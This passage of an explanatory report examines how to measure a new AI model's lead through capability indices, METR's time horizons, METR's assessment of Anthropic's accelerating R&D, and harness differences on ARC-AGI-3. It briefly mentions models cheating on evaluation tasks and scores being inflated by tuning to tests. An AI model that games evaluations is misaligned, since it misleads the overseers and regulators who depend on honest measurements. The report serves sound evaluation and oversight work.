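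New models are more likely than old ones to have seen a benchmark's questions during training, because their developers collected the data later, after people had had more time to post the questions and discuss the answers online. Testers can check for this by comparing the new and old models on questions that they have kept private or that they wrote after both models had finished training. If the new model's lead shrinks on those questions, some of it probably came from memory. Developers can also inflate a model's score by deliberately tuning it to the test.

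### How an index combines many benchmarks

When a benchmark becomes saturated, testers move on to a harder one, often without running older models on it. The new model and the baseline model may then have few tests in common. Comparing their average scores would be unfair, since a weak model that took only easy tests could average higher than a strong one that took hard tests.

A capability index avoids this by estimating how hard each benchmark is at the same time as it estimates how capable each model is. The method that Ho and colleagues developed, with funding from Google DeepMind, is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It predicts a model's score on a benchmark from this formula:

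score = σ(α × (C − D))

- **C** is the model's capability. Each model has one value of C, which applies to every benchmark.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D scores 50%.
- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which shows how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope. One that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallow slope.
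- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

The formula comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. In the classic version, each question has its own difficulty and slope. Epoch AI used that version for an index of mathematical ability in its 2026 report. ECI instead uses each benchmark's average score because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

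Rearranging the formula shows how it relates to log-odds:

log-odds of the score = α × (C − D)

If two models take the same benchmark, its difficulty cancels out, so the difference between their log-odds is α times the difference between their capabilities.

A small example shows how the fitting works. An existing model called Aspen and a new one called Hazel take three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Aspen | Hazel | Lead in points | Lead in log-odds |
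|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 95.3% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Medium | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 1 |
| Hard | 11.9% | 50.0% | 38.1 | 2 |

Before fitting anything, the tester has to choose a zero and a unit, because capability has no natural ones. Adding ten to every C and every D would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling every C and D and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues gave one benchmark, a set of common-sense questions called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In the example, the tester can give Easy those values.

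Aspen's capability is then 2, the log-odds of 88.1%, and Hazel's is 3, the log-odds of 95.3%. On Medium, the log-odds rise from 0 to 1 between the two models, so the slope is 1. Aspen scores 50%, so the difficulty is 2. On Hard, the log-odds rise from −2 to 0 over the same difference in capability, so the slope is 2. Hazel scores 50%, so the difficulty is 3. A single lead of one unit of capability fits all three leads in percentage points, even though they looked quite different.

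The same numbers allow comparisons between models that have no test in common. An older model, Birch, took only Easy and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. A later model, Cedar, took only Hard and scored 88.1%. Its log-odds are 2, and solving 2 = 2 × (C − 3) gives a capability of 4. Cedar is therefore four units ahead of Birch.

The formula would have fitted any scores perfectly, because the tester used Aspen and Hazel's six scores to work out six unknowns. The perfect fit is therefore no reason to trust the formula. The Easy scores alone determined Hazel's lead. Suppose Easy has 500 questions. If Hazel had solved ten more of them, it would have scored 97.3%, and its lead would have been 1.6 units instead of 1. The other two slopes would have changed to keep the fit perfect.

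A real index has far more scores than unknowns. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which leaves 253 values to estimate once the zero and the unit are fixed. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, so Birch and Cedar would not have qualified. They then used a computer to find the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

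Epoch AI scales its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic calculates its own version, AECI, largely from internal benchmarks, and a score of 160 on AECI is not equivalent to 160 on the public index.

### What a single number leaves out

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can capture everything a model can do, but they use one because it is simple and works reasonably well. Their formula accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

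The exceptions show how models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a version of SWE-bench, the test of fixing software problems. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. A separate analysis that Ho and colleagues cite found two main patterns in the scores: general capability, and a pattern its author named "Claudiness", which combined strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Whether one number is enough can also depend on the test researchers use to check. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that two kinds of test gave conflicting answers for economic benchmarks for frontier models.

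A model can therefore have a small lead on the index and a large one in a skill that matters for safety. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes an unreleased Anthropic model that was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, or about a month of progress, but had made a big jump on a test of how well it could stand in for the company's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that the AECI figure was too low because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and hadn't given it a broad set of skills. A regulator worried about automated AI research would learn more from that test than from the index.

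The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding new information. Some of their scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different ways.

So few existing models do well on the hardest benchmarks that the difficulty of these benchmarks is uncertain, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates it. A new model that is the first to score well on such a benchmark may therefore get too much credit, at least until other models catch up and the estimate improves.

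Even the S-shaped curve is an assumption about how many easy, medium and hard tasks a benchmark contains. With the logistic curve, a rise from 90% to 95% represents 3.7 times as much progress as a rise from 50% to 55%. If task difficulty follows a normal distribution, the figure is 2.9. With a Cauchy distribution, which has many more extremely easy and extremely hard tasks, it is about 20. The curves differ most near the top and bottom, so the choice of curve matters most when a benchmark is close to saturation.

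### Turning points into months

Few people have any feeling for what half a unit of capability means. Dividing a lead by the yearly rate of progress turns it into time:

lead in months = 12 × lead in points / points gained per year

Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier had been advancing by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on their original scale, and the next best models in their list, o3 and Grok 4, scored 2.51. GPT-5's lead of 0.14 units equals about three months of progress, or between two and a half and just under four months if we account only for the uncertainty in the yearly rate.

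The lead in months also depends on which years the tester uses to calculate the rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend whose slope could change once, they found that progress had sped up in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. GPT-5's lead equals almost five months of progress at the older rate and less than two and a half months at the newer one.

Different indices can also disagree about whether progress has sped up. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared four measures: ECI, the length of tasks that models could complete, its mathematics index and an index built from a set of programming tasks called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well they predicted later results. All the measures except the WeirdML index showed strong evidence of an acceleration. The best fit was one straight line for older models and another for reasoning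 models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The second line started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions developers haven't been training them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures on which progress did accelerate are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers have focused their training. A rate taken from these measures may be too fast for other abilities, in which case the calculation would understate how many months a lead in those other abilities represents.

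A developer could truthfully report a new model's lead over either the best existing model or the trend, but the two figures can differ. Suppose the best existing model scored 150 six months ago, exactly on a trend that rises by 15 points a year, and a new model now scores 159. The new model leads the best existing model by nine points, or about seven months of progress. But the trend has since risen to 157.5, so the new model is only 1.5 points above it, or a little over a month ahead.

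After an unusually strong release, the next model may be above the long-run trend but below the best existing model. A rule about what a release adds to the abilities people already have should use the lead over the best existing model rather than over the trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If the rate of progress changes, a lead of a given number of months represents a different gain in capability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, tried to establish whether Anthropic's rate had changed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. A METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, working roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. The team held around 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks,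 training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

The staff saw scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither requested nor received access to try those models, so the study is an independent analysis of Anthropic's results, not new tests.

| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
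|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The earlier period in METR's overall judgement runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the result as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", which is a fair summary of the central estimate, although the uncertainty around that estimate is large.

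The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. When METR changed the assumption about difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything has changed, and 2.9 would mean that Anthropic is making almost three years of progress a year. METR also noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were becoming saturated, which is when the assumed shape of the curve matters most.

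METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case benchmarks would understate how good its models are compared with competitors' models.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview could explain the data, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models make that explanation less likely, but they don't rule out a jump combined with faster progress. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform*,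 dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fitted well.

The number of months a given lead represents depends on whether progress jumped once or accelerated lastingly. A single jump leaves the rate of progress unchanged, so the lead equals as many months as before, while a doubling of the rate halves that number. It is hard to tell quickly which has happened. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average. METR used different data and a different analysis, so that figure doesn't apply directly to its results, but it is a good reason to look for evidence beyond the index.

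METR had other evidence, but readers can't see most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) still considers the central finding significant. The public has a credible outside group's conclusion and some of the benchmark data, but can't check the rest of the evidence.

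Some facts about the process affect how far to trust that conclusion. METR kept control of its methods and findings, and it was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed material. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

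METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Much of the evidence behind this estimate is redacted.

### Using an index as a release test

METR's figures are already relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's policy, a doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

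The disagreement began in the summer. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR used the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

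More precise arithmetic would not settle whether the estimate of 1.97 meets the threshold of two, because the range runs from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate, so a slow baseline would overstate how close the company is to it.

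The spread causes the same problem for a rule about a single new model. Suppose a regulator requires extra testing for any model that leads by more than three months, and a new model leads the best existing one by six AECI points. The chart that dprkay redrew shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 15. The results below hold that earlier rate fixed.

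| Assumed acceleration | Points per year | Six-point lead in months | Extra testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 16.5 | 4.4 | Yes |
| 1.4 times | 21 | 3.4 | Yes |
| 1.9 times | 28.5 | 2.5 | No |
| 2.9 times | 43.5 | 1.7 | No |

The model and its scores are the same in every row, so whether the developer passes or fails depends on an assumption that METR's data were not enough to confirm or rule out.

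The table also shows that a limit in months becomes looser as progress speeds up. A three-month limit allows a lead of 3.75 points when progress is 15 points a year, and just over seven when it is 28.5. If the rule is meant to catch unfamiliar models, it shouldn't loosen in this way, because a seven-point jump is just as unfamiliar when progress is fast. The regulator could avoid the problem by setting the limit in points, or by fixing the yearly rate in advance and changing it only after a public review.

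A limit set in index points still depends on how the index is built. A rate of progress is the lead of later models over earlier ones divided by the time between them, so an assumption that changes the estimated rate can also change the lead between two models. The regulator therefore needs to specify the version of the index, the benchmarks in it and the shape of the curve before the developer tests the new model. Otherwise the developer could try several reasonable analyses and report the one with the smallest lead.

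It also matters whether outsiders can repeat the calculation. Ho and colleagues published their code, so anyone can rerun it with different benchmarks or without a doubtful score. Outsiders can't do this with AECI, which depends largely on Anthropic's internal benchmarks. A company may have good reasons to keep its benchmarks private, since private questions are less likely to leak into training data. But if its release decision depends on the index, someone outside the company needs access to the individual scores and permission to publish how much the new model's lead changes under different assumptions.

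## Comparing the length of tasks that models can complete

METR also measures models in hours of human work, which are easier to understand than a nine-point lead on a capability index for anyone who doesn't know the index's scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

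### How METR measures a time horizon

METR explains its method on a web page of its results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR was using in the spring of 2026. The easiest are as simple as looking up a fact online, and the longest take a person up to about 30 hours.

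METR then pays people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These people have about five years' relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. Each task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR sets the task's length to the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two attempts, that is the square root of the product of the two times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

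Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and use other tools. METR adjusts the set-up using a few practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each of the remaining tasks. Staff look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. The process takes at least a week or two.

Models usually do worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

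ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

- **p** is the chance that the model completes the task.
- **t** is the time a person needs for the task, in minutes.
- **a** is higher for a more capable model.
- **b** shows how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The left side is the log-odds of success, which are zero when the chance is 50%. Setting it to zero and solving for t gives the time horizon, h:

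h = 2^(a / b)

Suppose a hypothetical model called Alder has a = 6 and b = 1. Its time horizon is 2⁶ minutes, or 64 minutes.

| Human time | Log-odds of success | Alder's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 32 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 128 minutes | −1 | 27% |
| 256 minutes | −2 | 12% |

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Alder's 80% horizon is about 25 minutes, the task length at which the log-odds of success equal 1.39.

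A time horizon measures task difficulty, although people often take it to be the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

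METR times people who are new to each task, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project could do. METR also doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task, so it would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times.

### Turning a ratio of horizons into months

The longest time horizon among tested models has grown exponentially, doubling at a fairly regular interval. The natural way to compare two models is therefore to count the doublings between them:

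lead in months = doubling time in months × log₂(new horizon / old horizon)

The number of months a rise represents depends only on the ratio of the two task lengths, so a rise from five minutes to 12 minutes counts the same as a rise from five hours to 12 hours.

For example, *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of roughly five hours. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, gives its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours. The ratio is 2.4, and log₂(2.4) is 1.26, so Opus 4.6 was ahead by about one and a quarter doublings. How many months that represents depends on the doubling time.

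| Assumed doubling time | Lead of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months (Cotra's estimate for early 2026) | 4.4 months |
| 4 months | 5.1 months |
| 7 months (the average from 2019 to 2025) | 8.8 months |

The rise from five hours to 12 took ten weeks, or 2.3 months. If horizons double every four months and Opus 4.5 was on the trend, Opus 4.6 was almost three months ahead of the trend, compared with five months ahead of Opus 4.5.

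Both horizons need to come from the same version of the tasks and the analysis. The newsletter Natural20 gave the horizon of Opus 4.6 as 14.5 hours instead of 12, probably because it used METR's figure from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Comparing 14.5 hours with a corrected horizon of five hours for the older model would overstate the lead by a month, giving 6.1 months instead of 5.1 if the doubling time is four months.

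METR's chart also omits some recent models. In May 2026, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those for which it had no time horizon. An existing model may therefore have a longer time horizon than any on the chart, in which case comparing a new model only with those on the chart would overstate its lead.

### How uncertain the lead is

METR's estimates have wide margins of error, which Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, described in a January 2026 note for METR. At the time, METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. METR calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its own tasks and fitting the curve again to each. In 2.5% of the samples, the horizon fell below the interval.

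OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR evaluated in November 2025 using the original tasks, had a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. If horizons double every four months, Opus 4.5 was 3.3 months ahead. It would have been more than two months behind if its horizon were at the bottom of its interval, and almost a year ahead if it were at the top.

That calculation treats the OpenAI model's horizon as exact, although the interval around it ran from 75 to 350 minutes. But both models took the same tasks, and Kwa accepts that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than single estimates. He still sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If horizons double every four months, a 10% longer horizon is a lead of about two weeks, and a 20% longer one is a lead of about one month.

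A regulator with a limit of three months would have to detect a horizon 68% longer than the old one. Kwa had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was three and a half hours or six and a half. The difference between those two figures corresponds to more than three and a half months of progress.

To narrow the interval, METR would need more tasks, because running a model more often on the same tasks doesn't help much. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs, each by one model on one task. If the runs were independent, the usual curve would predict that every run has the same result in about 60% of the sets, but the actual figure was 83%. A model that has failed a task six times will probably fail again, so a seventh attempt adds little.

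Horizons at higher success rates are even harder to measure. A model that fails half the time is not useful for many purposes, so the 99% horizon would be worth measuring. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of task lengths. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model would fail them, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

METR publishes an 80% horizon, but Kwa warns that it isn't fully independent of the 50% figure. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, a and b, so the results on long tasks also affect its shape on short ones. If a new version of Alder solved more of the longest tasks and did as well as before on the others, its fitted curve would become flatter, and its 80% horizon could fall. A regulator who looked only at the 80% horizon could conclude that the model had become weaker.

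### Errors in the human times

The horizon also depends on how accurately METR knows the length of each task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. These gaps most affect the results for the best models, because the longer tasks distinguish those models from one another, and Kwa reported in January that most of the longer tasks had no human timings.

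*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while treating the human times as uncertain, which made the intervals 14% wider. Including people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

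An error in task lengths distorts a comparison between models only if it is proportionally larger for some tasks than for others. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, every horizon is also 2.3 times as long, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. But suppose the old model's horizon falls among tasks that people have done, and the new model's falls among longer tasks whose lengths experts have only estimated. If those estimates are twice as long as they should be, the new model's lead will be too large by about one doubling, or roughly four months.

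ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster than the people who did the easier tasks would have. If so, the harder tasks would seem too short compared with the easier ones, and a new model's lead would seem too small.

*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a way to estimate the length of tasks without timing people on each one. It estimates each task's difficulty from the results of many models, uses METR's tasks to learn how difficulty relates to human time, and applies that relationship to benchmarks without human timings, such as the hacking exercises in Cybench. This is far cheaper than paying people to work for days. But the relationship may not be the same for other kinds of task. Hours estimated from models' results are also no longer an independent check on the models, so a horizon based on them would be closer to a capability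 index converted into hours.

### Why equal ratios can be unequal gains

The formula for the lead in months treats every doubling as an equal step. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's equation assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time a task's human time doubles. They replaced this straight line with a curve, f, that could bend but never fall:

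ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂(t))

The curve f, which is the same for all the models, converts human time into difficulty for an AI. It turned out to be close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Between those lengths, longer tasks are hardly any harder for a model than shorter ones, so a small improvement in ability can greatly lengthen a model's horizon.

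Going from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings, so at a four-month doubling time the formula would give a lead of about 13 months for each.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curve by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting the results on others. It predicted better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, which are now far behind the frontier. For models with horizons of several hours, the straight line was a reasonable approximation, so the flat stretch is a stronger objection to the older half of METR's chart than to recent comparisons.

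There is no reason to expect that difficulty will keep rising with length at the same rate for tasks that take weeks. If it levels off again at 40 hours, the next model could have a very long horizon without being much more capable, while if it rises steeply, a big advance in ability could increase the horizon only slightly.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest comparing the models' abilities, the values of a, directly when the hours are doubtful. When they plotted these values on a suitable scale, the chart was almost identical to METR's. METR's ranking of models may therefore be more reliable than the number of hours it gives for each.

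### A lead in software is not a lead in everything

Almost all of METR's tasks involve programming or similar work, so a longer horizon on them may not indicate much about a model's abilities in other fields. METR found that horizons had also grown exponentially in other fields, but from very different levels. According to Kwa, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those on METR's tasks, but horizons for tasks that require a model to use a computer by reading its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

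In some collections of tasks, the time a task takes a person is hardly related to whether a model can complete it. Kwa cites OpenAI's results on a set of paid freelance software jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours of work, but OpenAI found no link between price and how often a model completed the job. Kwa doesn't know why. If length doesn't predict success, the fitted curve is almost flat, and the point where it crosses 50% has no useful meaning.

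A time horizon is only a partly independent check on a lead measured with a capability index. Donahue compared index scores with METR's horizons and found that, for 14 recent reasoning models, the scores accounted for almost 98% of the variation in the horizons. When both measures show that a new model is ahead, they therefore confirm the lead less strongly than two unrelated tests would. The close fit also does not mean that an index can replace a horizon for small leads, because a formula can separate very weak models from very strong ones and still put two similar models in the wrong order.

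### When the tasks become too easy

In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported that METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

The formula shows why the estimates become so imprecise. Suppose a model completes 70% of the longest tasks, which take a person 30 hours. The task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is longer than any task METR has, so the estimate depends on b, the steepness of the curve. The horizon is 54 hours if b is 1 and 97 hours if b is 0.5. Both estimates fit the same results on the longest tasks, but the difference between them is equivalent to more than three months of progress. If the baseline model's horizon is also longer than any of the tasks, nobody can calculate a meaningful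 ratio.

METR's reports on new models show how the evidence for its judgements has changed. In November 2025, it called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "on-trend" and supported this with a measured horizon, which critics could compare with the chart.

METR had much weaker evidence for calling Claude Mythos 5 "on-trend" in its June 2026 summary of its tests on the model. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not establish one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and completed some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR said its results were consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, and that a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic suggested the same.

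The results on the 38 tasks set no upper limit, so they are also consistent with an advance well above the trend. METR did find some weaknesses. The model occasionally misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It added that a more confident assessment would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

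By September, most of METR's evidence came from the developer. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on its background knowledge of trends and on what Anthropic gave it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had access to the model for ten working days and ran a few tests of its own. These included an open-ended research task with a written report, a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

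Anthropic then wrote that Mythos 5.1's contribution to speeding up the company's research was in line with current trends, and that METR's findings were consistent with this. METR had worked largely from Anthropic's own data, so its agreement is weaker confirmation than a finding from independent data would be. But METR could ask about details that Anthropic doesn't publish, and with 212 scores, one lucky result is unlikely to change the conclusion.

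For Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, METR (2026) used five tasks in its own tests, again over ten working days. It wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it did not aim to verify whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anyone who uses such a report to apply a release rule therefore has to decide for themselves whether the model crossed the threshold.

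In its November 2026 summary on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR reached a stronger conclusion, that the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It based this mainly on a strong result in the training contest and on what Anthropic said in the questionnaire and an interview. METR made these observations in September, before it finished its much more detailed assessment of Anthropic.

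A regulator couldn't tell from the phrase "a substantial step" whether Mythos 5.2 was two months ahead or eight. The comparison is also with another Anthropic model, so it does not show how far Mythos 5.2 was ahead of the best models from other companies. The word "verifiable" limits the conclusion to tasks whose results are easy to check.

Anthropic could review and edit METR's text on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final version. This matters more for a judgement in words than for a published number such as a time horizon, which anyone with the raw results can recalculate. If an editor changes "large" to "substantial", outsiders can't check which word fitted the evidence better.

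### METR's longer and less tidy tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment and colleagues to its time horizon chart. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions include more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

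The new tasks extend the scale, but they make the problem of human timings worse. Getting four people to attempt one 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work. Newsroom America describes the human times for the longer tasks as estimates. If the trend continues, a 40-hour horizon will grow to 160 hours in a little over seven months, so METR will soon need tasks that take a person a month of full-time work.

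METR's update also uses its own index, MCI. An index can help compare the strongest models because it can rank them without a reliable figure for how long people would need to complete the tasks. But a lead in index points is harder to interpret than a lead in hours.

The update also tested judgement, which is important in research but hard to score automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Developers find judgement harder to train than programming or mathematics, since it may take months to learn whether a research question was a good choice.

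A model could therefore have a time horizon twice as long as its predecessor's and be no better at deciding what to work on. A model could also be better at deciding what to work on without having a longer time horizon, and METR's chart might miss that improvement. If staff reject every design from both the old model and the new one, both score zero, even if the new model's designs came much closer to being useful. To detect the difference, METR would have to grade the failed designs as well as counting the successes.

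## Giving the old and the new model an equal test

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored both higher and lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test, ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people can solve every game. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

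*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard software. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, which is probably its score with software adapted to Anthropic's models, because the figures for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in the same column match their scores with adapted software.

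| Software | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.2% | 70.3% | −10.9 |
| Adapted to each developer's models | 97.7% | 100% | 2.3 |

Anyone who compared Astra's 100% with Fable's 81.2% would report a lead of almost 19 points, far more than either row supports.

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's ability. Testers can create a false lead by eliciting the new model better than the old one, or hide a real lead by eliciting it worse.

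In this case, the difference was the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves and, according to The Decoder, discards the rest of its reasoning after each action. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long histories instead of cutting them off.

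ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that the standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well each model works with the features its developer designed for it. Customers can use those features, so the adapter scores are a better guide to what a release adds to people's abilities. But with adapters, both models score so close to 100% that the test barely distinguishes them.

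Using the same interface for every model does not guarantee a fair test either. OpenAI objected to the standard harness in July. Part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of connection that lacked features Claude's connection already had. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

### Separating the model from the effort

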